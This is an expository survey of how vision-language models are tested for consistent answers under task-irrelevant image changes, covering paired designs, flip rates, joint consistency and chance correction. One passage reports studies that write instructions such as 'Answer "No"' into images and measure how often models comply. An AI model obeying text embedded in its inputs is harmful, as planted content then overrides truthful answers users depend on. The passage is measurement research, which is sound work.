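# Measuring whether vision-language models give consistent answers when task-irrelevant visual attributes change

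## Which visual changes should leave an answer unchanged?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. One of the most common tests of these models is visual question answering, where the text is a question about the image, such as how many people it shows or what colour a car is. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model gives the gold answer, meaning the answer counted as correct. Accuracy on a fixed set of images doesn't measure whether the model would give the same answer if an image looked slightly different. To test this, researchers change the image and keep the question.

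In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture of butterflies and asked, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered yes. They then shifted the picture two pixels to the left, wrapping the columns pushed off the left edge around to the right, and the model answered no. The shift is barely visible. The model's probability for "yes" swung widely from one small offset to the next instead of staying near one half, so the model wasn't simply undecided. Both pictures show the same number of butterflies, so we can tell that one of the two answers is wrong without knowing the correct answer.

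The original picture is the base image and the shifted copy is a variant. Comparing the two is a paired design. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) represents each pair as two triples of image, question and answer, (I₁, q₁, a₁) and (I₂, q₂, a₂). In its visual tests, the two triples have the same question and gold answer but different images. Pairing matters because questions vary greatly in difficulty. If a model scored lower on a set of foggy photographs than on a different set of clear ones, the cause could be the fog or harder questions in the foggy set.

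The method comes from image classification, where a model names the object in a picture. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to a standard set of photographs. ImageNet-P changes a photograph slightly from frame to frame to measure how often the model's label changes. Later that year, *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) extended the idea to question answering by deleting objects from photographs, and CARETS followed with blurred, masked and cropped backgrounds.

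### Irrelevance depends on the question

A classifier has the same task on every image, so the designer of a test can decide once and for all whether fog or a slight tilt ought to matter. In question answering the decision depends on the question. Let T be a change, I an image and q a question. T is irrelevant to q on that image if

gold(T(I), q) = gold(I, q),

that is, if the correct answer for the changed image equals the correct answer for the original. A property of the image that can change in this way is a task-irrelevant attribute. The size of the change in pixels plays no part in the definition. Converting a photograph to greyscale alters almost every pixel and leaves "How many people are in the image?" untouched, while recolouring one small traffic light can reverse the answer to "Is the light red?".

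*Self-Aug* (2025), a method for adjusting how a VLM generates its answers, gives examples of questions paired with an image change that would invalidate the answer. Inverting the colours does this to "Are there any green beans in the image?", because green turns into its complement, but does not affect a question about whether a mirror hangs above a television. Turning the image upside down invalidates the answer to the mirror question. Random cropping could invalidate the answer to "Is this photo taken indoors?" by removing the trees needed to answer it.

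Whether rotation should change an answer also depends on the question. NaturalBench, one of the test sets that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, includes questions such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?", and a squirrel that climbs up in the base image climbs sideways after a quarter turn. The answer to "Is the man wearing a gray suit?" should stay the same at any angle. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model sort the questions by whether their answers depend on orientation, then rotated the images in 30-degree steps through a full circle. Answers changed much more often on the orientation-dependent questions, as they should. A considerable number also changed on the other questions, and only those changes count as inconsistency.

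Some visual changes alter the correct answer in a predictable way. A mirror image swaps left and right, so a question about which of two objects is on the left should get the opposite answer. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) uses mirroring this way to train models in spatial reasoning, along with changes to brightness, contrast and saturation, which do not affect spatial relations. A model that gave the same left-right answer for an image and its mirror image would appear consistent but be wrong about one of them.

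Even questions on the same topic can differ in which visual changes are irrelevant. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) asks people and VLMs to pick which of two objects has the same material as a reference object when the shape or lighting differs. Lighting is irrelevant to that question, but it can matter when the question is which object looks glossier, because two objects of the same material can differ in apparent gloss.

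Gold answers bring a complication of their own. VQA v2, a widely used set of questions about photographs, has ten human answers per question and gives full credit to any answer that at least four of the ten people gave, so more than one answer can be right. A model that changes from "couch" to "sofa" has changed its wording and nothing else. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, therefore treat the correct answer as a set. Write A(s) for the set of correct answers to an input s (an image with its question), s₀ for the original input and M(s) for the model's output, with differences of format removed. Their test rests on the implication

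A(s) = A(s₀) ⟹ M(s) ∈ A(s₀).

If a visual change preserves the set of correct answers, the model's output must fall within that set. Duan and colleagues point out that whether a change preserves the correct answers depends on how the image and the text relate, so it can't be determined from the change alone. A count of changed outputs, they note, therefore mixes real failures with correct reactions to a changed input. Agarwal and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by keeping only questions that all ten people had answered the same way.

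### Changes that keep, remove or add content

A flip (a different answer to the variant than to the base image) does not always mean the same thing, even when the change leaves the gold answer alone. A cyclic shift like the one in the butterfly example preserves every pixel's value and, except in a thin strip at the edge, its neighbours, so lost evidence cannot explain a flip. Only a few questions need care, such as one about the leftmost object, which a large enough shift could move to the right-hand side.

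Blur, noise and strong compression remove information. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that a corruption can be benign or destructive depending on its severity, which is why they test five levels. If a question asks for a house number and the image is so blurred that a 3 looks like an 8, someone who sees only the variant can't read the number. The correct answer for that variant is then "cannot tell", even though the house number hasn't changed. A tester who copies the gold answer from the base image has unknowingly broken the definition. The gold answer for a variant must be the one that the variant supports, and if it supports none, a flip is not the model's error.

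CARETS measures how much this matters. Jimenez and colleagues took photographs in which people had marked the position of every object, kept the boxes around the objects in the question, and obscured or removed the rest by blurring it at three strengths, masking it with a uniform colour, or cropping to the smallest rectangle that held the boxes. By design, these changes preserved everything the question concerned. Yet human answers, each a majority vote of five people, were consistent on only 89.0 per cent of the pairs of original and altered images, compared with 96.6 per cent when the question was reworded and 98.8 per cent when the options were reordered. Part of the 11-point shortfall is ordinary human noise, but the rewording result shows that such noise can be small. Much of the rest probably reflects the loss of context that people had been using to recognise the object. The six models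 tested were consistent on 78.6 to 83.8 per cent of pairs, which is 16 to 21 points below perfect consistency and 5 to 10 points below people.

Deleting an object can similarly weaken the visual evidence for the correct answer. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the ball from a photograph of a soccer field, all three of their models changed their answers to tennis. The field and the players are still visible, so the gold answer stands and the models are wrong. But the ball was a reasonable cue, so a flip after its removal is weaker evidence of a defect than a flip after a two-pixel shift.

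Overlaid text can affect a model in several ways at once, because it covers part of the picture, adds edges and letters, and may contain an instruction. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by drawing the same boxes three times, once with an instruction such as "Answer is X", once with random characters and once empty. On multiple-choice questions, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer in 19.2 per cent of the pairs with an instruction, 6.4 per cent with random characters and 4.3 per cent with an empty box. Covering the picture accounts for about 4 points, the presence of letters for another 2, and the meaning of the words for nearly 13. Most of the changes in the instruction condition therefore have little to do with how well the model sees the picture. They are still errors, since the correct answer has not changed,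 but they occur because the model follows instructions written in the image, and reading the scene more accurately would not necessarily prevent them.

The direction of the errors fits that explanation. When Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote 'Answer "No"' across images whose gold answer was yes, accuracy fell from 73 to 52 per cent, and with 'Answer "Yes"' it rose to 81 per cent. Added text may be relevant, however, when the question is about writing in the picture. At least one overlay changed the answer for 58 per cent of the images in that category, compared with 12 to 18 per cent in the other categories of the same test set, and some of the new answers may be correct for the altered picture.

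The changes that Rosenfeld and colleagues call benign vary by this standard. The cyclic shifts, of up to 16 pixels, keep the whole image. Cropping discards a margin, which the researchers judge harmless for the vast majority of images, and scaling to nine tenths of the size discards some fine detail. The overlays add new content, and the researchers consider them the least benign of the changes. A single flip rate over all 27 variants of an image averages over these differences.

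### How researchers secure irrelevance

Drawing the picture with a program gives the most exact control. *VisualFLIP* (2026) builds some of its pairs from 13 hand-written templates, so the code that draws the scene also determines the answer. Its pairs test small changes that should reverse the answer, but the same templates could vary colour or position while keeping the answer fixed. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing systems, edits the source files of 153 charts, graphics, web interfaces and slides. Each of its 1,740 cases therefore has an exact target image and a mask of the pixels that should differ, which makes any stray alteration easy to detect.

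Researchers who control how an image is drawn still have to decide which visual changes are relevant to the answer. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) shows models a storyboard of an agent's run through MiniGrid, a simple simulated grid world, and asks a yes-or-no question about the agent's goal. Its style variants apply fixed adjustments of colour, contrast, brightness or sharpness. If the goal names a coloured object, the adjustment must be mild enough that blue still looks blue. The paper separately scores changes to what the agent did, to test whether the model notices them.

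Programs can draw charts and toy worlds well, but photographs have to be edited, which takes many precautions. Agarwal and colleagues began with photographs in which people had outlined every object belonging to one of 80 categories. To identify the objects a question concerned, they compiled a long list of synonyms, so that "he", "biker" and "lady" all map to the category "person". A category absent from both question and answer became a candidate for deletion if its largest instance covered less than a tenth of the image and it overlapped by less than a tenth with the objects the question concerned. An image-generating network then filled the gap.

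The procedure assumes that an unmentioned object is irrelevant. To test this, three people checked 4,960 of the edits, all drawn from those on which at least one model had changed its answer, since these are the cases where a faulty edit can inflate the flip rate. All three accepted the original answer for the edited image in 91.3 per cent of cases. Discarding the rest would lower one model's measured flip rate from 7.9 per cent to about 7.2. That error is tolerable in a headline figure, but it could obscure a half-point difference between two models.

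Another approach is to filter the questions. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a rule that drops every question with words such as "left", "top", "behind" or "clockwise" before applying geometric changes in training, which cut 8,082 questions to about 7,000. The rule requires no human labour, but it is based only on wording, so it would keep "What number is on the shirt?" even though mirroring the picture can make the number unreadable. The language model that sorted questions for Rosenfeld and colleagues also received only their text, so some of the flips in the orientation-independent group may come from misclassified questions.

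The usual safeguard is to have people check the visual changes, but the result depends on what they are asked to decide. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) studies VLMs that grade edited images and adds supposedly harmless cues to those images. Annotators looked at 30 examples of each cue and answered "no", "slightly" or "yes" when asked whether it changed the underlying edit. One of the two batches also included sham interventions as controls. When only "yes" counted as a failure, a small inset failed in 2 of 30 cases and the sham in none, a difference that was not significant. When "slightly" also counted, the inset failed in 11 of 30 and the sham again in none. A tester could therefore report the same inset as validated or unsafe, depending on the threshold. The annotators also knew the study's hypothesis, which is a reason to prefer the stricter threshold.

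Duan and colleagues automate the check with a separate VLM. It first decides whether the altered input still has the original answer, without seeing the tested model's output, and then decides whether that output is wrong. Filters had already removed variants likely to change the answer, but only 81.7 per cent of the apparent failures, counting altered images and altered questions together, passed both steps. The confirmed failures matched human labels in 88.8 to 94.6 per cent of cases, so the automated judge reduces false failures but does not eliminate them.

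An edit can also alter more than its designer intended. Duan and colleagues make their variants with a network that encodes an image as a grid of codes, swaps some of the codes and redraws the picture. Redrawing can change colours, counts or lettering even when no code is swapped, so they send the base image through the same network and compare each variant with the redrawn original. ImageNet-C has a milder version of this problem because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also carries some compression damage. Whenever a tool leaves traces of its own, the base image needs to pass through it too. When pictures are generated from a written description, the gold answer also needs checking, since the generator may draw a different number of chair legs than the description specifies. For this reason, *SABRE* (2026), which includes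 such counting questions, takes the reference answer from the verified image.

### Generated pairs that differ in a social attribute

Zhao and Yamasaki (2025), in *Exploring Fairness across Fine-Grained Attributes in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the paired design to attributes that no pixel filter can change, such as a person's race, the style of a living room or the air quality in a street. They tested whether these attributes affect a model's answers to questions where they should be irrelevant.

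Zhao and Yamasaki started from captions of everyday photographs and had the language model GPT-4o propose attributes that might bias a judgement. This produced 12,848 candidates. Filtering them by GPT-4o's ratings of their social impact left 3,857, from which Zhao and Yamasaki picked 378 by hand in five categories. For each attribute, GPT-4o wrote five questions and five pairs of image descriptions that were identical except for the attribute. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 turned the descriptions into pictures, giving 1,890 questions and 3,780 images in total. The pictures were filtered with an automatic score of how well an image fits a text. Each picture had to reach a minimum score with its own description and fit that description at least as well as its counterpart's.

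This benchmark has no gold answers. Zhao and Yamasaki argue that gold answers to such questions may themselves contain human bias, and that scoring refusals as correct hides cases where a model refuses to answer about one group but answers freely about another. They instead require that knowing the attribute a_b leave the uncertainty about the answer aₜ roughly unchanged, which they write as H(aₜ | a_b) ≈ H(aₜ). A model answers each question on all ten pictures, and GPT-4o judges whether the five answers on one side, including refusals, differ from the five on the other. The consistency rate is the share of cases in which GPT-4o finds no difference.

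| Model | Demographic | Cultural | Geographic | Behavioural | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 65.9% | 54.5% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 39.6% | 41.1% | 47.1% | 42.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 49.0% | 42.9% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.0% | 45.5% | 41.4% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 52.8% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 48.0% | 48.4% |

All five models were most consistent on demographic attributes such as race and gender. Zhao and Yamasaki conclude that culture, surroundings and behaviour influence the models more than demography does, and that fairness research has been too narrow. LLaVA-1.5, the only open model, was only one point more consistent on demographic attributes than on cultural ones.

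The low numbers may reflect unintended differences within the image pairs. The generator draws each scene anew, so even when two descriptions differ in only one phrase, the pictures may also differ in faces, furniture or light. The filter checks that the intended attribute is present but not that everything else stayed the same, and Zhao and Yamasaki report no human inspection of the pairs. Unintended differences could also explain the ranking of the categories. Changing the gender of one figure may leave most of a scene in place, whereas changing the weather or the site of an accident means redrawing much of it, which introduces more incidental differences.

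The attribute is less clearly irrelevant here than in the butterfly example. One question asks how environmentally conscious the residents of a house are, given a picture of a modern or a classic interior. Neither picture settles that, but interior style might still be informative about the people who live there. Whether it is can be tested, but Zhao and Yamasaki assume that it isn't. Their result would be easier to interpret if they also compared two groups of five pictures generated from the same description. If GPT-4o flagged differing answers between those groups almost as often, most of the inconsistency in the table would come from the image generator and the small group size, and only the excess over that baseline could count as an effect of the attribute.

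## What do accuracy differences, flips and joint consistency measure on a pair of images?

Since a base image and its variant share one gold answer, each question in a paired test falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model is right on each image. *Polytropos* (2026), which compares results on original images and their reconstructions, calls the cells kept, lost, gained and neither. A lost answer is a harmful flip, from right to wrong, and a gained answer is a helpful flip, from wrong to right.

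| | Right on the variant | Wrong on the variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on the base image** | J (right both times) | H (harmful flip) | a |
| **Wrong on the base image** | G (helpful flip) | N (wrong both times) | 1 − a |
| **Total** | b | 1 − b | 1 |

Each letter stands for a share of all questions, so a is the accuracy on the base images, b the accuracy on the variants, and J the joint accuracy. When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can be wrong both times in two ways. It can repeat the same wrong answer (S) or replace it with a different wrong answer (W), so N = S + W. The usual measures are sums and differences of these shares:

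- accuracy difference: b − a = G − H
- answer flip rate: F = H + G + W
- joint consistency rate: C = J + S = 1 − F
- joint accuracy: J = a − H = b − G

The table gives the two accuracies as a = J + H and b = J + G, so subtracting one from the other cancels J and leaves helpful flips minus harmful flips. S and W are in neither total because an answer that is wrong both times adds nothing to either accuracy. The accuracy difference therefore depends only on the difference between the numbers of helpful and harmful flips, not on the total number of flips.

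Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right on the base images and 790 right on the variants. Many different combinations of changes to individual answers could produce those totals. In case A, 10 right answers become wrong and nothing else changes. In case B, 110 right answers become wrong, 100 wrong answers become right, and 40 wrong answers turn into other wrong answers.

| | Case A | Case B |
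|---|---|---|
| Right both times (J) | 790 | 690 |
| Harmful flips (H) | 10 | 110 |
| Helpful flips (G) | 0 | 100 |
| Same wrong answer (S) | 200 | 60 |
| Different wrong answer (W) | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy difference | −1 point | −1 point |
| Answer flip rate | 1% | 25% |
| Joint consistency rate | 99% | 75% |
| Joint accuracy | 79% | 69% |

Accuracy falls by one point in both cases, but in case B one answer in four depends on a change irrelevant to the question. Flips from wrong to right offset most of the flips from right to wrong in the accuracy total, even though they occur on different questions. Whether a one-point drop could be due to chance also depends on how many answers flipped.

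### What the two accuracies allow

The two accuracies limit joint accuracy but don't determine it:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b).

The upper limit holds because a question with two right answers counts towards both accuracies. The lower limit comes from counting right answers. The example has 800 + 790 = 1,590 across 1,000 questions, so at least 590 questions must have two. Joint accuracy can be anything from 59 to 79 per cent. If being right on the variant were statistically independent of being right on the base image, joint accuracy would be a × b, or 63.2 per cent. Case B, at 69 per cent, is closer to that figure than to the maximum.

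The flip rate has limits too:

|b − a| ≤ F ≤ min(1, 2 − a − b).

An answer can flip only if at least one of the two answers is wrong. Across 1,000 pairs of answers, accuracies of 80 and 79 per cent mean 200 + 210 = 410 wrong answers, so the flip rate can be anywhere from 1 to 41 per cent. This range shrinks as accuracy rises. The maximum flip rate is 80 per cent when both accuracies are 60 per cent, but only 4 per cent when both are 98 per cent. Nearly equal accuracies are therefore much better evidence of stable answers when the model makes few errors.

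*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses the same kind of limit in a study that reorders the options of multiple-choice questions. For K options and accuracy A, the cap on the flip rate is min(1, K(1 − A)). With K = 2 and A as the mean of a and b, this becomes the upper limit above. With four options, the cap imposes no restriction once accuracy is 75 per cent or lower, but even there flip rate and accuracy had a strong negative rank correlation (−0.88). The relation also held when accuracy and flips were measured on different questions, so it isn't just a by-product of computing both from the same answers. More accurate models tend to flip less, but this tendency doesn't show whether a particular model resembles case A or case B.

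### Two answer options

If a question has only two possible answers, W is zero, because the only alternative to the wrong answer is the right one. The flip rate is then H + G, and together with the two accuracies it determines the whole table:

H = (F − (b − a)) / 2 and G = (F + (b − a)) / 2.

Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state in *TIVS* that the accuracy difference times the number of questions equals helpful minus harmful flips, and that for yes-or-no questions the flip rate times the number of questions equals their sum. Their experiments change a model's visual tokens, the lists of numbers into which it converts an image, but not the image itself. In one experiment they shuffled the tokens of TinyLLaVA, a small VLM, in three random orders and asked it 192 questions from POPE, a yes-or-no test of which objects a picture contains. Accuracy fell by 0.17 points on average, while 4.69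 per cent of answers flipped. That is 27 flips over 576 comparisons and, by the formulas, 14 were harmful and 13 helpful. In an earlier run with 64 questions, accuracy was 78.1 per cent both before and after shuffling, but two right answers had become wrong and two wrong ones right.

Qiao and colleagues forced the model to choose between "yes" and "no" by comparing its scores for the two words. A model that writes its answer freely can also refuse or say something else. Even a yes-or-no question then has more than one kind of wrong answer, so the two formulas no longer hold exactly.

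*RAMP* (2026) reports similar cancellation when the method of reading out the answer changes, for instance from a bare yes or no to a choice between options A and B. On 500 matched POPE questions, SmolVLM-500M changed from wrong to right on 40 and from right to wrong on 39. Its accuracy moved by only 0.2 points, although 15.8 per cent of its answers changed. Flips can also partly offset each other when accuracy drops sharply. TinyLLaVA lost 119 right answers and gained 38, so its accuracy fell by 16.2 points, a net loss of 81 right answers. These results show how flips can cancel in an accuracy difference, but they are not evidence about visual robustness because the images stayed the same.

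### Harmful and helpful flips on changed images

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, count both kinds of flip for changes to the image itself. They apply 49 kinds of change, most of them at three strengths, to questions from two multiple-choice tests. Their definitions are

Flip⁺ = Pr(right on the clean image and wrong on the changed one),

Flip⁻ = Pr(wrong on the clean image and right on the changed one),

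Δ = Flip⁺ − Flip⁻.

The plus sign marks the harmful flips. Saxena and colleagues also subtract changed accuracy from clean accuracy, so a positive Δ is a loss in accuracy, whereas a positive b − a is a gain.

One of their changes, histogram equalisation, spreads an image's brightness values more evenly. On MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, it turned 5.1 per cent of answers from right to wrong (harmful flips) and 1.6 per cent from wrong to right (helpful flips), averaged over nine models. On MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question and covers professional-level subjects, the figures were 2.7 and 2.6 per cent. The total share of answers that flipped was similar on the two tests, at 6.7 and 5.3 per cent, but accuracy fell by 3.5 points on MMBench and only about 0.1 on MMMU-Pro, where harmful and helpful flips nearly cancelled out.

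The starting accuracies explain much of this. The nine models answered 85 to 91 per cent of the MMBench questions correctly, so helpful flips were possible on only the few they got wrong. They answered only 31 to 42 per cent of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly, so helpful flips were possible on a much larger share of questions.

Flip⁺ and Flip⁻ together also give only a lower limit on the answer flip rate, because neither includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The outcome-flip rate in *Polytropos*, which adds lost and gained correct answers, omits these changes too. In case B, the outcome-flip rate would be 21 per cent, compared with an answer flip rate of 25 per cent. The gap could be much larger on MMMU-Pro, because the models get most questions wrong and each question has nine wrong options.

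### Which questions to divide by

A model can lose only answers that were right and gain only answers that were wrong. Harmful flips as a share of all questions therefore can't exceed a, and helpful flips can't exceed 1 − a. Two models with different base accuracies have different opportunities to flip, which makes their rates hard to compare. The remedy is to divide each kind of flip by the questions on which it could occur:

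- share of right answers lost: H / a
- share of wrong answers corrected: G / (1 − a)

In case B, the model loses 110 of its 800 right answers (13.75 per cent) and corrects 100 of its 200 wrong ones (50 per cent). The two kinds of flip are almost equally common as shares of all questions, but the wrong answers are far less stable than the right ones.

In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) found two models whose order depends on whether helpful flips are divided by all questions or only by those the model first got wrong. They enlarged images or placed them on a larger white canvas, which keeps the content but changes how a model divides the picture into tokens. Helpful flips made up 8.5 per cent of all questions for Qwen3-VL-2B and 8.3 per cent for Llama-3.2-11B, so the Qwen model appeared slightly less stable. But the Qwen model had also started with more wrong answers, on 53.4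 per cent of questions against 50.1 per cent. As a share of those initial errors, helpful flips were 15.9 per cent for Qwen and 16.6 per cent for Llama, which reverses the order. Both gaps are small, so the result is better evidence that the choice of denominator matters than that either model is more stable.

In the same results, Qwen3-VL-8B and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B had nearly equal rates of harmful flips, at 12.1 and 12.3 per cent of all questions. But their base accuracies were 62.7 and 35.2 per cent, so Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 19 per cent of its right answers and LLaVA-1.5-7B about 35 per cent.

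Schild and de Melo propose the Prediction Variance Score (PVS), which they define as the share of initially wrong answers that a change makes right, or G / (1 − a). But the published values, 0.409 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.477 for Llama-3.2-11B, are more than twice the ratios above. If a typical change had corrected 40.9 per cent of the Qwen model's errors, helpful flips would have added about 22 points to its accuracy, while harmful flips removed only 9. The helpful-flip figures show no such gain. The score may count an error as corrected when any of several image sizes corrects it, in which case it is not a pairwise rate.

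Papers don't always state the denominator of a flip rate clearly. Saxena and colleagues give two sets of harmful flip rates for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench and describe both as the fraction of questions that were right on clean images and became wrong. The two rates are 36.3 and 32.4 per cent for strong upsampling, which enlarges the image by interpolation, and 32.9 and 29.1 per cent for strong elastic distortion. In both cases the lower rate is about nine tenths of the higher one, which matches the model's clean accuracy of 90.2 per cent. The higher rates are therefore probably shares of the initially right answers, and the lower ones shares of all questions. Comparing one model's rate from the first set with another's from the second would introduce a difference of several points that has nothing to do with the models.

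The denominator also affects how to read a claim that changing the images helps a model. Averaged over all changes on MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B had 0.85 harmful flips for every helpful one, and its accuracy rose slightly. Saxena and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model hardly relies on the images in that test. But before the changes, 31.5 per cent of its answers were right, so it had more than twice as many wrong answers to correct as right answers to lose. It lost about 7.5 per cent of its right answers and corrected about 4 per cent of its wrong ones, so the ratio of 0.85 partly reflects the low starting accuracy.

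Some studies count only flips to a particular wrong answer. *VisualTrust* (2026) shows models videos with a misleading claim written on the screen and counts flips to the wrong answer that the claim supports. It divides the number of these flips by the number of questions the model answered correctly without any claim, because a model that was already wrong hasn't been misled. It also measures how often models flip to the same wrong answer when the on-screen claim is accurate. Comparing the two rates separates the effect of the claim's content from the effect of having text on the screen.

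Accuracy differences can also have a denominator. Saxena and colleagues divide the drop by the model's visual gain, which is its accuracy with clean images minus its accuracy from the text alone. Strong upsampling lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMBench by 26.3 points, which was 55 per cent of its 48.2-point visual gain. Strong elastic distortion lowered its accuracy on MMMU-Pro by only 7.4 points, but the visual gain there was just 7.1 points, so the model did worse than with no image. The ratio is unstable when the visual gain is small. If the gain had been 10 points, the same 7.4-point drop would have been 74 per cent of it.

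Conditional rates are also calculated from fewer questions. Schild and de Melo recommend having at least 75 initially right and 75 initially wrong answers. Saxena and colleagues used an MMBench sample of 869 questions, on which a model with 90.2 per cent accuracy makes about 85 errors. That is barely enough to estimate how many errors a change corrects.

The right denominator depends on what the rate is for. Harmful flips divided by all questions measure how often users will lose a right answer, since that rate includes how often the model was right in the first place. The conditional rates are better for comparing the stability of two models with different accuracies.

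### Agreement by chance

A model can give the same answer to both images by chance. If it guessed at random among K options, independently for each image, its answers would match with probability 1/K, which is 50 per cent with two options and 25 per cent with four. A raw consistency of 75 per cent is therefore further above chance on four-option questions than on yes-or-no questions.

Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, rescale consistency to remove this effect. If c is the observed consistency and c₀ the value expected from guessing, the rescaled score is

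(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀) if c is at least c₀, and (c − c₀) / c₀ if c is below c₀.

A model that always agrees with itself scores 1, a model that guesses scores 0, and a model that never agrees with itself scores −1. A raw consistency of 75 per cent becomes 0.5 with two answer options and 0.67 with four. When Qiao and colleagues rounded TinyLLaVA's visual tokens to 4-bit precision, exactly half of its 192 yes-or-no answers flipped, which gives a score of 0, and its accuracy fell to 49 per cent.

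Schmalfuss and colleagues used the rescaled score to compare how sensitive VLMs are to changes in the picture and in the wording of the question. They tested 22 models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. In six sets, each question shows two pictures and asks which has more of some property, such as "Which animal has longer fur?", with "Left" and "Right" as the options. The seventh is a cleaned version of MMBench with an average of 3.7 options per question. The table gives the average consistency between the original and each change that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

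| Change to the wording | Rescaled consistency | Change to the image | Rescaled consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned into an instruction | 0.78 | Blurred | 0.79 |
| Shortened | 0.73 | Rotated by 90 degrees | 0.67 |
| Made longer | 0.63 | Brightened | 0.63 |

The averages for the two kinds of change are almost equal, 0.71 for wording and 0.70 for images. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that VLMs are about equally vulnerable to both. That holds for these six edits, but there is no common scale for comparing an amount of blur with an amount of extra wording, so different strengths of blur or rewording could have produced a gap in either direction. The results also vary widely between sets of questions. Under rotation, consistency was 0.79 on one set of comparisons and 0.53 on another. With two options, those scores correspond to flip rates of roughly 10 and 24 per cent.

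The study also included changes that alter the correct answer, and for these it scored a model as consistent if its answer changed. Models averaged 0.09 when a key word was replaced with its opposite, and 0.00 when one of the two pictures was swapped out so that the other became the correct choice. The score of 0.00 means that, on average, the models changed their answers no more often than if they had guessed.

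Besides consistency, PARC has a reliability score that combines accuracy with certainty. Its basic form is (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty, where certainty is higher when the model's probabilities leave fewer options plausible. A score near 1 means the model is confidently right, and a score near −1 means it is confidently wrong. Across the 22 models, reliability and consistency rose together, and InternVL2-40B scored highest on both. Schmalfuss and colleagues infer that users don't have to trade one for the other when choosing a model.

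Rescaling for random guessing doesn't remove agreement that comes from a bias towards one answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" at random 90 per cent of the time, regardless of the image and independently for each question. Its two answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so its rescaled score is 0.64, slightly above the average for brightened images in the table. A model that always answers "yes" scores a perfect 1. In general, if a model outputs option k with frequency pₖ on the base images and qₖ on the variants, the agreement expected by chance is the sum of pₖqₖ over all options. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, subtracts this amount instead of 1/K. Kappa would be about zero for the 90 per cent "yes" model and is undefined for the model that always answers "yes", because all of that model's agreement is expected by chance.

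### Two meanings of "consistency"

In PARC, two answers are consistent if they match, whether or not they are correct. *MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) defines consistency similarly but also accepts answers that are similar in meaning. Models in its tests write free-form answers, and a stricter rule for matching different wordings gives a higher flip rate.

Other work uses "consistency" only for answers that are all correct. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) reports "perfect consistency" on groups of related questions about one photograph. The measure excludes wrong answers that agree with each other, which the paper acknowledges as an imperfection. This is tolerable there because the question designers made sure that any wrong answer contradicts something else in its group. That reasoning doesn't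 apply to image pairs, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both images without contradicting itself.

For an image pair, the first meaning of consistency is J + S and the second is J alone. The model in case A is 99 per cent consistent by the first meaning and 79 per cent by the second. The choice of meaning can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and never changes an answer scores 100 per cent by the first meaning and 60 per cent by the second, while the model in case B scores 75 and 69 per cent.

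In practice, more accurate models do not always have higher same-answer consistency. In one *MM-R3* task, models had to infer what a hidden region of an image contained, and models such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA were less accurate than others but more consistent. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2026) notes that even leading models with high average accuracy can give different answers to equivalent inputs.

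*VisualFLIP* calls the share of pairs with two right answers "pair accuracy". This is joint accuracy, so the limits max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b) apply. But the edits in that benchmark reverse the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer to both images must be wrong on at least one. The benchmark's "collapse rate" counts those repeated answers among pairs where the model got at least one image right. That denominator stays the same if the original and edited images are swapped, unlike the one in H / a, which treats one image as the starting point.

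"Joint consistency rate" doesn't appear to be an established term in this literature. It is useful because "joint" indicates that the model must give the same answer for the base image and all its variants, and "consistency" indicates that the answer need not be right. With a single variant, the rate is one minus the answer flip rate, but with several it also depends on how many there are. If a paper publishes the five counts J, H, G, S and W, readers can calculate every measure on an image pair except the corrections for guessing, whatever names it uses.

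## How do the number of variants and the model's own randomness affect the scores?

Most tests make several variants of each base image, which gives every question more than one chance to flip. Let y₀ be the model's answer to the base image and y₁ to y_K its answers to K variants. The measures for a single pair then extend as follows:

- mean flip rate: the share of all base-variant pairs in which the variant's answer differs from y₀
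- any-flip rate: the share of questions on which at least one variant's answer differs from y₀
- joint consistency rate: the share of questions on which all K + 1 answers are the same, which is one minus the any-flip rate
- joint accuracy: the share of questions on which all K + 1 answers are right
- answer entropy: H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ for one question, where pₐ is the share of its K + 1 answers that equal a

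With one variant, the mean flip rate and the any-flip rate both equal the answer flip rate F.

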